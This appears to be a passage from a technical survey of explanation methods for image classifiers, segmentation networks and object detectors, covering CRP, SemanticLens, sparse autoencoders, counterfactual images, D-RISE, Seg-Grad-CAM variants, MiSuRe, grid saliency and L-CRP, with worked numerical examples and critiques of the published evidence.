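They also asked people recruited online to judge whether a black border had influenced a network's predictions, with 25 people for each explanation method.

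| Explanation | Correct when the border had an influence | Correct when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

People who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance but were the most confident. CRP had the best results but the lowest ratings for clarity. All participants knew to look for the border, so the study shows that CRP helps people confirm a suspicion but doesn't show whether it helps them form one.

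CRP is also useful for segmentation, since ordinary heatmaps there often just resemble the predicted mask, as Dreyer and colleagues observed.

### Searching a network's units with words

A network can have thousands of channels, too many to inspect by eye. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that makes them searchable. For each channel, SemanticLens collects about 30 image crops that activate it strongly and passes them to a second model of the CLIP type. This model represents images and text as vectors in a common space, so that a photograph of a palm tree lies close to the words "palm tree". SemanticLens averages the crops' vectors into one vector per channel, and an engineer can search these by typing a description.

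The tool can also find unexpected concepts. The engineer lists the concepts expected for a class and looks at the relevant units that match none of them. For the class "ox" in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, these units responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, who appear in the training images as farmers ploughing with oxen. The search also found no unit that matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, so images of these breeds may form a weak slice.

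To test whether the unwanted concepts mattered, SemanticLens generated pictures without oxen. A palm tree, a cart or an Indian person alone rarely raised the "ox" score to the level of real ox photographs, and the AUC for separating the generated pictures from the real photographs by score was above 0.98. With all three concepts in one picture, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five labels in more than half of the pictures. Testing each concept separately would have missed most of this effect.

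The team then examined 26 more classes and found that all relied partly on background or spurious features, such as snow for "shovel". If all classes do this, an engineer cannot tell which ones are weak from the presence of such a feature and still needs error rates.

Averaging the crops also assumes that they have something in common. If a unit responds to both dogs and violins, its average vector may lie between the two and match neither search.

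### Does one unit carry one concept?

Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel as one concept for simplicity, but acknowledge that several channels may encode a concept together. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. For example, one unit in Inception v1 (GoogLeNet) responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this unit as a reason to interpret something other than single units. The standard explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores them as overlapping directions in activation space.

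If that is right, directions are better candidates for concepts than units are. A concept activation vector is one such direction, but it needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder finds many directions without labels. It is a small second network that takes a layer's activations a and computes

f = max(0, Wa + b) and â = Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts W, b and the directions dᵢ to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term makes the reconstruction â accurate. The second pushes most of the values fᵢ to zero, so each image uses only a few directions, even though the dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has units.

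The reconstruction is never perfect, so the dictionary describes a slightly different network from the one under test. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) also lists standard sparse autoencoders as unstable, because repeated training runs can yield different features. Its method splits a unit without changing what the network computes. It takes the image regions that activate the unit most, groups them by which units in the previous layer caused the activation, and divides the unit's incoming weights among the groups.

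Suppose a unit computes 2 × fur + 3 × strings + 1 × edges, and responds to both dogs and violins. DUNE could replace it with a dog unit, 2 × fur + 0.5 × edges, and a violin unit, 3 × strings + 0.5 × edges. For a dog with fur and edges both at 1, the new units give 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 3. The groups reflect only the images supplied, so a concept missing from those images stays hidden inside the unit.

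Researchers disagree about how often vision networks need this treatment. Bağcı and colleagues show that one unit in DINOv2, a large modern vision model, responds to dogs, violins and oceans. The SemanticLens paper reports several polysemantic units in VGG-16, and more specialised units in wider and more accurate networks.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence. Almost none of the units in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after retraining with an improved architecture of the same size and the same training data. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks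 the unit for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. The same report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis.

Most of the other recent evidence concerns language models. Cammarata estimates that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but found some polysemantic neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output rather than what activates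 them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

None of these figures can be assumed to hold for a pedestrian detector. The retrained Inception v1 is better evidence for vision, but it covers only one network design, and a tester usually receives a finished network. The DINOv2 unit shows that mixtures still occur in modern networks, but it doesn't show how common they are.

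Settling the dispute would help less in finding faults than one might expect, because even if every unit has one clear meaning, engineers still have to check what the network uses it for in each class. The watermark channel in VGG-16, for example, arguably detects a single concept, thin pale lines, which is a spurious cue for safes but a valid one for pumas.

### What a counterfactual image has to achieve

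Counterfactual images avoid the problem of naming units. As Delzer and Bender note, comparing a counterfactual with the original image shows what the decision depended on. In general form, the search looks for

x* = argmin over x′ of ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ r(x′).

The first term is large if the model's output f(x′) is far from the desired output y′. The second measures how much the image has changed, and the third how unrealistic it is. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

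Suppose a network gives a pedestrian in a dark coat at night a score of 0.3, below its cut-off of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Altered image | Score | Average change per pixel | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 0.95 | 1 | No |
| Lighter shoes | 0.35 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Lighter coat | 0.70 | 4 | Yes |
| Same street in daylight | 0.90 | 70 | Yes |

The lighter coat is the best counterfactual, since changing the shoes doesn't change the decision and switching to daylight changes far more of the image than necessary. A heatmap could have highlighted the coat but not shown that its brightness mattered. Unlike methods that hide patches, a counterfactual can also show the effect of properties that cover the whole image, such as darkness or fog.

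Without the third term, the result would be noise that fully satisfies the first two conditions but explains nothing a person could use. For example, Kim and colleagues made a network 99% confident that an image without a zebra showed one, using changes too small for people to notice.

### How generative models keep the image realistic

It is hard to write down a formula for realism, so most methods use a generative model trained on real photographs. Some generators turn a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). The method first finds a list that reproduces the original photograph, and then changes the numbers instead of the pixels:

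z* = argmin over z of ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ d(x, G(z)).

Every candidate is now an image the generator can produce, which rules out most invisible noise. Coherent changes are also easier to make, since a small step in z may lighten a whole coat, including its folds and shadows.

Another method uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The method adds some noise to the photograph and removes it in many small steps, adjusting the image at each step so that the network's output moves towards y′. Adding more noise at the start allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

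Both versions normally need the gradients of the network under test. A tester who sees only its outputs has to try many edits instead, which takes far more queries.

### How the generator's biases enter the explanation

A counterfactual image depends on the generator as well as on the network, and both may have learned the same accidental patterns. Suppose all the cows in the generator's training photographs stand on grass. When the search removes the cow, the generator may also replace the grass with sand. An engineer could then conclude that the network relies on grass, even if it responded only to the animal. An engineer could also miss a real reliance on grass, because the most informative image would be a cow on sand, which this generator may be unable to produce.

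A similar doubt applies to the ox experiment, because its pictures came from Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator. If the generator added an ox-like animal to some of the carts, the higher "ox" scores were partly correct.

Generators also tend to lose small or rare details. A distant pedestrian or a faint watermark may vanish when the generator reproduces the photograph, before the search makes any edits. Engineers can detect this by running the network on the unedited reproduction. If the score already differs from the original photograph's, they can't attribute the whole difference to the edit. They can also restrict the edit to a chosen region, which keeps the street dark while the coat gets lighter, but they must already suspect the coat.

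## Saliency maps for segmentation and object detection

A segmentation network computes a score for each class at each pixel, which comes to almost ten million scores for a street scene of 512 by 1,024 pixels and 19 classes. The first step is therefore to choose which scores to explain.

### Choosing the request region

The simplest saliency map for segmentation explains the prediction of one class at one pixel, which reduces the task to classification. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond* (Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova, 2024) points out that this is not much use, because someone would have to look through thousands of maps to understand one class in one image. Most methods therefore combine the maps for many pixels.

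Let yⱼ be the score for the chosen class at output pixel j, and let Rᵢⱼ be the contribution of input pixel i to that score. The combined map is a weighted sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · Rᵢⱼ.

The output pixels with non-zero weights form the request region. Dreyer and colleagues give them all the same weight, but a tester could instead weight them by the network's confidence.

Nobody has to compute the maps one by one, because a sum of gradients equals the gradient of the sum:

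Σⱼ wⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = ∂(Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ)/∂xᵢ.

Adding up the weighted scores gives a total, Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ, that can be used like a classifier's single score. One backward pass from this total is enough. Shapley values can also be computed for the total directly, and LRP can start from many output pixels at once.

The choice of region can change the conclusion. Suppose a street scene contains two pedestrians, and only the left one is on a zebra crossing.

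| Request region | Left body | Right body | Crossing | Crossing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel on the left foot | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 56% |
| One pixel on the left head | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Left pedestrian (both pixels) | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Both pedestrians | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 17% |

The crossing is the main evidence for the foot but hardly stands out in the map for the whole class. Large objects also dominate the class map. If a nearby pedestrian fills 4,000 pixels and a distant one fills 60, the nearby one supplies more than 98% of the pixels summed for the map. A tester who suspects a weakness with distant pedestrians should explain each one separately.

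Many testers use the predicted mask as the request region. This works for false alarms but not for misses, since a pedestrian the network labels as road has no pixels in the "pedestrian" mask. To explain the miss, the tester must take the region from the correct labels and ask what raised or lowered the "pedestrian" score there.

### Explaining one box from a detector

A tester can explain a single detection by tracing the detector's score for one class in one box back to the pixels, ignoring all other outputs. Dreyer and colleagues do this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The resulting map shows which pixels contributed to the box's label, such as "pedestrian", but doesn't explain the box's position.

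D-RISE covers both. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, hide random parts of the image, as in RISE, and run the detector on each masked copy. They compare every candidate box j with the target box t:

s(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) · cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) · Oⱼ.

L is the position of a box, and P is its list of class probabilities. The cosine is close to 1 when two of these lists have similar proportions. O is the detector's estimate that the box contains an object of any kind, and D-RISE omits O for detectors that don't compute it. The best match determines each mask's weight, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of all masks.

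| Candidate box in one masked copy | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian", 10 pixels too far left | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| "Cyclist", exactly in place | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

This mask gets a weight of 0.46. The three factors are multiplied, so a box has to match on all of them to score well. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) adapts the method to the newer detector YOLOv8. The adaptation concentrates on position and objectness, so it is less suited to explaining why a detector confused two classes.

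D-RISE can also explain missed objects, because its target doesn't have to be a box that the detector produced. In one photograph the detector missed a backpack, but the heatmap still highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that the network recognised the straps as evidence of a backpack and probably discarded the detection at a later step, such as the removal of overlapping boxes. A map with no relevant regions would suggest that the network had never learned the necessary features.

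Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE with the detector YOLOv3 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The most salient pixel fell within the object's outline for 85% of detections, compared with 52% for plain gradients and 42% for Grad-CAM. D-RISE also had the best insertion score, at 0.56 compared with 0.46 for plain gradients and 0.41 for Grad-CAM, but its deletion score was barely better than that of plain gradients (0.044 compared with 0.046). The insertion and deletion comparisons favour D-RISE because they used its own similarity score, while the other two methods explained only the class. D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image with 5,000 masks.

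### Seg-Grad-CAM and its successors

*Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020) adapts Grad-CAM to segmentation by replacing the class score with the sum of that class's pixel scores over a chosen region. The rest of the calculation stays the same, including averaging the gradients over each feature map.

A U-Net shrinks the image to small feature maps at a "bottleneck" and then enlarges them to label every pixel. In a U-Net trained on Cityscapes, saliency maps from the bottleneck were the most informative. Saliency maps from later layers increasingly resembled the predicted mask.

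When Vinogradova and colleagues explained a network's "sky" prediction over the whole image, the heatmap was strongest on a tree. They wrote only that trees may be informative, and they did not alter the trees to check. Gipiškis and colleagues go further than this evidence when they cite the result as a network that detects the sky primarily because of nearby trees.

There is a particular reason for caution with Seg-Grad-CAM. The request region affects only the weight of each feature map, and the method then applies that weight across the whole image. Vinogradova and colleagues note that the heatmap can therefore extend beyond the part of the image that the network can use for the chosen pixel. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, criticise the method on the same grounds. A feature map with two positions is enough to show the problem:

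| | Left position | Right position |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the summed score | 1 | 0 |
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
| Seg-Grad-CAM (average gradient × activation) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM (gradient × activation) | 1 | 0 |

Seg-Grad-CAM averages gradients over all positions, so it can highlight a position most strongly even when a small change there would not affect the score. Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM avoids this by multiplying each activation by the gradient at the same position. Seg-XRes-CAM also preserves spatial differences in the gradients, but it pools them over small windows whose size the user has to choose.

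*Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues, 2024) introduced Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM and tested it on U-Nets that segment street scenes, dental X-rays and CT scans of kidneys. When explaining the segmentation of cars, Seg-Grad-CAM also highlighted sky, trees and road, while the new method highlighted only cars. For a wisdom tooth, only the new method marked the area around the tooth. The method fails on very small images because their bottleneck feature maps have too few positions.

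This comparison was purely visual. Rheude and colleagues also cite a classifier for collapsed lungs, for which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart. They call this an error because the network should use the lung. But the network may actually have used the heart, so the example doesn't show that Grad-CAM was wrong. The gradient argument in the table supports their method much better.

### MiSuRe: the smallest region that is enough

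Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, ask how much of the image the network needs to produce nearly the same mask as it does from the whole image. They measure agreement between two masks A and B with the Dice score, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that don't overlap.

MiSuRe works in two stages. It first blacks out everything except the predicted object and runs the network again. If the Dice score with the original prediction is 0.9 or less, it widens the visible area by a few pixels and repeats. It then prunes this area by searching for a mask M that minimises, in simplified form,

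λ · size(M) + γ · roughness(M) + 1 − Dice(f(x ⊙ M), f(x)).

Here f(x) is the prediction for the original image x, and x ⊙ M is the image with the mask M applied. The constants λ and γ control how strongly the search favours small and smooth masks.

Hasany and colleagues compared it with Seg-Grad-CAM and RISE on artificial images, abdominal CT scans and photographs from COCO. The task on the artificial images was to segment three items of clothing arranged in a triangle and ignore the others. Each cell of the table gives the Dice score when the network is given only the highlighted region, followed by the size of that region relative to the object. RISE and Seg-Grad-CAM need a cut-off to turn the heatmap into a region, and the table uses the lower of the two cut-offs tested for each.

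| Images and network | MiSuRe | RISE | Seg-Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, U-Net | 0.965 / 0.63 | 0.995 / 26 | 0.665 / 27 |
| CT, U-Net | 0.797 / 11 | 0.935 / 319 | 0.431 / 254 |
| CT, TransUNet (partly a transformer) | 0.775 / 13 | 0.920 / 300 | 0.102 / 89 |
| COCO, DeepLabv3 | 0.810 / 0.22 | 0.883 / 9.2 | 0.693 / 5.5 |
| Seconds per image | 3.4 | 52 | 0.07 |

On COCO, about a fifth of an object's area was enough for a Dice score of 0.81, and the maps often showed little more than the outline. In CT scans, the network needed far more than the organ itself, perhaps because neighbouring tissue looks similar. In both kinds of image, segmenting small objects required more of the surroundings relative to the object's size, so small objects in unusual places may be worth checking.

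MiSuRe has an advantage in this comparison because it directly optimises the two quantities in the table. Its first stage may also reveal the object's class through the shape of the cut-out. A bus-shaped cut-out on a black background still looks like a bus, even if the network uses none of the pixels inside. The importance of outlines could therefore be partly a product of the method.

### Instance-level saliency for multiple sclerosis

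Multiple sclerosis leaves many separate lesions in the brain, so a saliency map for the whole lesion class combines the evidence for all of them. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) adapted SmoothGrad to explain one lesion at a time. They compute a gradient map for every output voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of the lesion. At each input voxel, they keep the gradient with the largest absolute value, with its sign, and average the results over 50 noisy copies of the scan.

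They chose the largest value because averaging would make large lesions look less important. If an input voxel has a gradient of 2 for one output voxel of a four-voxel lesion and 0 for the other three, the average is 0.5, while a one-voxel lesion with the same gradient would get 2. They also adapted Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, by giving each position its own weight.

The data came from 687 patients and about 4,000 MRI scans. On the test set, the network had a Dice score of 0.60. The highest value in a lesion's map varied with whether the network was right:

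| Region | Number | Median peak value |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion found | 3,050 | 2.00 |
| False alarm | 1,818 | 1.63 |
| Lesion missed | 789 | 1.20 |
| Random region without a lesion | 1,010 | 0.47 |

All the differences were highly significant, so peak values might help to flag errors. But with thousands of regions, even heavily overlapping groups can differ significantly, and Spagnolo and colleagues did not test how many false alarms a cut-off on the peak value would catch. Missed lesions are harder to flag this way, because someone has to point out the lesion before the method can explain it.

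In another experiment, everything around 178 lesions was blacked out and then gradually restored. The network detected all of them only once 7 mm of healthy tissue was visible around each. Its scores kept rising until 12 to 15 mm was visible.

### Shapley values for three-dimensional scans

KernelSHAP needs the network's output for many combinations of visible and hidden regions. *Explainability of Image Semantic Segmentation Through SHAP Values* applied SHAP to single pixels and to areas, in a system that detects oil slicks at sea. KernelSHAP takes more computation on three-dimensional scans, because networks usually process them as many overlapping blocks, called patches.

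In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation KernelSHAP needs in two ways. They hide regions only within the part of the scan that can affect the request region, and they reuse the original output for every patch that contains no hidden voxels. They replace hidden tissue with the CT value of air.

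They trained a network on 32 CT scans to segment lymph nodes and the spleen, and explained its output on eight others. As units to hide, they compared whole organs, regular blocks, and blocks cut along organ boundaries. To test the explanations, they hid the units in order of importance and measured how fast the network's score fell. On a normalised scale where higher is better, the results were as follows:

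| Score explained | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Blocks cut along organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the original mask | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| New false positives | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Time per explanation | 1 h 2 min | 2 h 32 min | 2 h 3 min |

Brioso and colleagues attribute the apparent lead of regular blocks on the first score mainly to blocks that contain the target itself. Hiding the spleen, for example, removes it from the prediction, which explains very little. Blocks cut along organs did best on false positives, from which a tester can learn more.

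Their formula for false positives, however, compares the altered prediction with the network's original prediction, not with the correct labels. It counts voxels that the network starts to label as target when part of the image is hidden. If the network had originally mislabelled part of the stomach as spleen, the formula would treat that part as correct. A tester looking for faults would need to replace the original prediction with the correct labels.

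### The objection that the maps copy the mask

Dreyer and colleagues object that heatmaps for segmentation and detection typically resemble the predicted mask or box, and so add little to what the tester already has. They may look alike because the network used only the object, in which case the heatmap is accurate but unsurprising. Or the tester may have picked a layer so close to the output that its feature maps already look like the mask.

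The second is easy to do by accident. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the last decoder layer, with the predicted polyp as the request region, and presents this as a way to highlight what contributes to the polyp "rather than background artifacts". Given what Vinogradova and colleagues saw in late layers, such a map would probably resemble the polyp even if the network had relied on the background. Using the bottleneck instead helps, but Hasany and colleagues consider that choice hard to justify too, because other layers also help determine a U-Net's output.

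One reply to the objection is to explain parts of an object instead of the whole. Dreyer and colleagues explain the wheels of a bus separately from the bus, and MiSuRe shows which part of an object is enough for the model to segment it. Another reply is to concentrate on errors. Gipiškis and colleagues consider explanations most useful when the segmentation is wrong. In a false alarm, for example, there is no real object for the map to trace. Hasany and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise wrong segmentations from features of MiSuRe's maps, with AUCs ranging from 0.72 for the pancreas to 0.98 for the left kidney.

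Other methods provide different kinds of explanation. Grid saliency identifies only evidence outside the object, and Dreyer and colleagues' L-CRP splits the heatmap by concept. *PiPS* (2026) shows typical examples that resemble parts of the image, without altering the network's output. In its user study, 26 people rated how similar and coherent the examples looked, but the study did not test whether the examples help people find faults.

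The objection therefore holds for the most common use, a map of a correctly segmented object. It applies much less to misses and false alarms, which are the cases that matter for finding systematic weaknesses.

### How to evaluate the maps

Insertion and deletion can be used for segmentation if the tester measures the Dice score between the new and original predictions instead of a class score. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, hiding parts of the input changes the scores less than in classification, so good and bad maps may be harder to tell apart. Tests of sufficiency, like those for MiSuRe, keep only the highlighted region and check whether the prediction stays the same. They must also account for the size of the region, since a map that highlights the whole image would otherwise pass.

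A third approach is to compare the map with an outline drawn by people. In *XAI-CLIP*, Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues (2026) hide parts of a scan only within the area where a second model locates the organ. They report that this raised the explanations' Dice score by 44.6% and IoU by 96.7%. Some improvement is almost inevitable, because a method that never tests the background cannot highlight it.

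Agreement with an object's outline is weak evidence that a saliency map explains a segmentation. If a tester used the predicted mask as the explanation, it would agree with the outline as well as the segmentation does, but it would contain no information about how the network produced the mask. It would probably also do well on deletion, because hiding an object usually removes it from the prediction. It would even pass the usual check of randomising the network's weights, since a random network produces a meaningless mask.

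Human judgement is an unreliable way to tell whether a saliency map shows what the model used. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), people recruited online found Grad-CAM's maps more focused on the object than HiResCAM's for most classes, even though Grad-CAM's maps extended beyond the locations the model used.

A better test is to train a network on images with a known misleading cue and check whether the saliency map highlights it. Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO and trained a detector on these images. Its average precision on ordinary images fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. When they moved the dot to an empty part of a picture, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot. The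 average heatmap for hydrants also had a bright spot at the top left, which could have alerted a tester who didn't know about the dot, although Petsiuk and colleagues already knew where to look.

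## Measuring how much a segmentation network relies on context

The dots on the fire hydrants were an artificial cue, but street scenes contain many natural ones. Riders sit on bicycles and cars stand on roads, so a segmentation network can use the surroundings to label an object that it could not identify from the object's pixels alone. Relying on context can cause errors when the surroundings change. For example, a network that depends on the bicycle may label a rider as a pedestrian when a parked car hides the bicycle.

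Ordinary saliency maps are poor at revealing dependence on context because the object usually takes up most of the map. A context explanation excludes the object and shows only which parts of its surroundings the predicted class depends on. Grid saliency produces such an explanation by removing the surroundings and finding which parts must be restored for the network to predict the class. A later method, L-CRP, leaves the image unchanged and locates the evidence for each concept.

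### Grid saliency

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, build up to context explanations through three optimisation problems. The first looks for the smallest part of the image that preserves the scores for class c at every pixel:

M* = argmin over M of λ‖M‖₁ + ‖max(f_c(x) − f_c(p(x, M)), 0)‖₁.

The mask M runs from 0 (replace) to 1 (keep), and λ sets the penalty on its size, as in Fong and Vedaldi's search for a preservation mask. The altered image is p(x, M) = x ∘ M + a ∘ (1 − M), where a is a fill such as plain grey. The second term sums the drop in the class score f_c at each pixel. Because of the maximum with 0, raising a score above its original value does not reduce this sum further.

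The second problem counts only the pixels in the request region R:

M* = argmin over M of λ‖M‖₁ + ‖R ∘ max(f_c(x) − f_c(p(x, M)), 0)‖₁ / ‖R‖₁.

Dividing by the size of R turns the loss into an average per pixel, so λ has the same effect for large and small objects. But the resulting mask would mostly cover the object itself, since the object is normally the best evidence for its own class.

The third problem therefore keeps the object visible throughout. It starts from p(x, R), which shows the object on a plain background, and lets the mask bring back parts of the surroundings:

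p_context(x, R, M) = x ∘ M + p(x, R) ∘ (1 − M),

M* = argmin over M of λ‖M‖₁ + ‖R ∘ max(f_c(x) − f_c(p_context(x, R, M)), 0)‖₁ / ‖R‖₁.

The result is the smallest amount of context that restores the object's scores to roughly their original level. As with other methods that hide pixels, this amount depends on what replaces them.

### Why the best mask can be empty

Suppose the request region has three pixels and λ is 0.05. Removing all the surroundings lowers the network's confidence at two of the pixels, and a mask of total size 2 restores most of the lost confidence.

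| Pixel | Original confidence | Object only | Loss | Object and some context | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.233 | | 0.017 |

An empty mask has a penalty of 0.233, all from lost confidence. The mask of size 2 has a total penalty of 0.117, with 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 for its size and 0.017 for the remaining lost confidence, so the method keeps it. Confidence at the second pixel ends up higher than it was originally, but this gain does not reduce the penalty.

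If the object alone had scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, adding any context would have increased the value being minimized, and the best mask would have been empty. Hoyer and colleagues treat an empty mask as a valid answer, meaning that the network can segment the object without its surroundings. They saw this mostly with large, clearly visible cars and pedestrians. After each search, their software checks whether an empty mask would have given a lower value.

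An empty mask doesn't prove that the network ignores context, because the result also depends on λ. With λ at 0.11 instead of 0.05, the mask in the example would have an objective value of 0.237, which is worse than the empty mask's, even though the network would depend on context just as much. The method also ignores surroundings that lower the score. If a wall behind a rider makes the network less confident in "rider", removing the wall raises the score, but the objective doesn't count this increase.

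### Digits on textured backgrounds

To test the method, Hoyer and colleagues needed networks whose dependence on context they knew in advance. They made small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with one background texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. The network had to segment the digit and classify it. In the unbiased version of the dataset, all 25 textures were equally likely with every digit.

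In the biased versions, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in one half of the background. Other digits never appeared with that texture when the bias was strong, but some did when it was weak. Combining ten digits with five of the textures gave 50 datasets for each bias strength. The trained networks learned the bias, since the IoU of the biased digit fell on unbiased images, and it fell further when the bias was strong.

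Two metrics measure whether a context explanation reveals this:

- Detection is the total saliency outside the digit divided by the area outside the digit. It should be high for the biased digit and low for the others.
- Localisation is the share of the saliency outside the digit that lies in the half with the biased texture. Guessing gives about 0.5.

With grid saliency, detection clearly separated the biased digit from the rest even when the bias was weak, and localisation was above 0.9. Hoyer and colleagues also adapted plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients by explaining the average score in the request region and discarding all saliency on the digit. Localisation for these variants stayed near 0.5. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, detection depended heavily on which texture carried the bias. Integrated gradients detected the bias but also gave high values for unbiased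 digits, so a tester would have trouble deciding which values are suspicious.

The comparison may be unfair to integrated gradients. The paper's formula averages the gradients along the path but omits the usual factor of input minus baseline. Without that factor, the values measure average sensitivity and no longer add up to the change in the score. If the code follows the formula, the experiment did not test the standard method.

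The most useful result is that grid saliency detected the bias using only biased images. The strongly biased digits resemble the cows that always stand on grass, where the bias doesn't show up in the error rate. However, the task was easier than a real one. The cue filled half the image, which suited a mask of only 4 by 4 cells, and only one digit in each dataset was biased, which left nine others for comparison.

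The test also exposed a limitation of grid saliency, which finds only evidence in favour of a class. Networks with a bias for nines also did worse on fours in the unbiased images, presumably because a four on the nine's texture looked like a nine. Grid saliency didn't show this because the texture was evidence against "four".

### Riders, bicycles and buildings

Hoyer and colleagues then applied grid saliency to the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. They added up the saliency on each class of surroundings and compared the totals with the classes present in a band of pixels around each object. For riders, the band contained mostly road, vegetation and buildings, but the saliency was concentrated on bicycles. For cars, it was concentrated on road, sidewalk and other cars.

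They also compared correct predictions with errors. The table shows what share of the context saliency fell on bicycles and on buildings.

| True class | Predicted class | Images | Bicycles | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 67 | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 217 | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 18% | 13% |

When the network mistook riders for persons, saliency shifted from bicycles to buildings. This may show only that buildings support the label "person", whether or not it is right, rather than that they caused the mistake. Each map explains the class that the network predicted, so the first row explains "rider" and the second explains "person". In the third row, where the network correctly labelled a person, buildings received 22% of the saliency, almost the same as the 24% for the mistaken riders.

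The two groups of riders also differ in other ways. In one of the paper's examples, the network labelled a rider's legs correctly but labelled the upper body as a person. The legs are next to the bicycle, while an upper body is more likely to have a building behind it. In other images, something may hide the bicycle. The error percentages don't account for how much bicycle or building surrounded each region. They also leave out all images where the best mask was empty, so they can't show how often context mattered at all.

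To establish a cause, one has to change the background and see whether the label changes. Hoyer and colleagues did this for a photograph in which the network had labelled a cow on a road as a horse. Grid saliency highlighted the road, and when they removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly. This is much better evidence of a cause than the percentages, although it comes from a single image.

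Small objects are mostly missing from these results. On Cityscapes the mask has 16 by 32 cells, each covering 64 by 64 pixels, which is too coarse for distant objects. Hoyer and colleagues therefore excluded objects smaller than 10,000 pixels from the statistics on whole objects, which left only 39 images with riders. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall covers at most 4,000 pixels, so it would have been excluded. For the analysis of errors, they lowered the limit to 625 pixels.

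### L-CRP and the context score

L-CRP, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the filtered backward pass of concept relevance propagation to segmentation and detection, which gives one heatmap per concept for a single object. If the object's outline or box is known, it is then easy to calculate how much of a concept's relevance lies outside it. The context score of concept i is the average of this share over n images:

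Cᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (positive relevance of concept i outside the object in image j) / (all positive relevance of concept i in image j).

Suppose a concept for stripes on the road contributes to the detection of three pedestrians. Its relevance outside the box is 0.9 out of 1.0 for the first, 0.6 out of 0.8 for the second and 0.3 out of 0.4 for the third. The shares are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.75, and their average gives a context score of 0.8. This score describes the concept's relevance, not the whole prediction. If the stripes supply 15% of the "pedestrian" score, stripes outside the box supply only about 12% of it.

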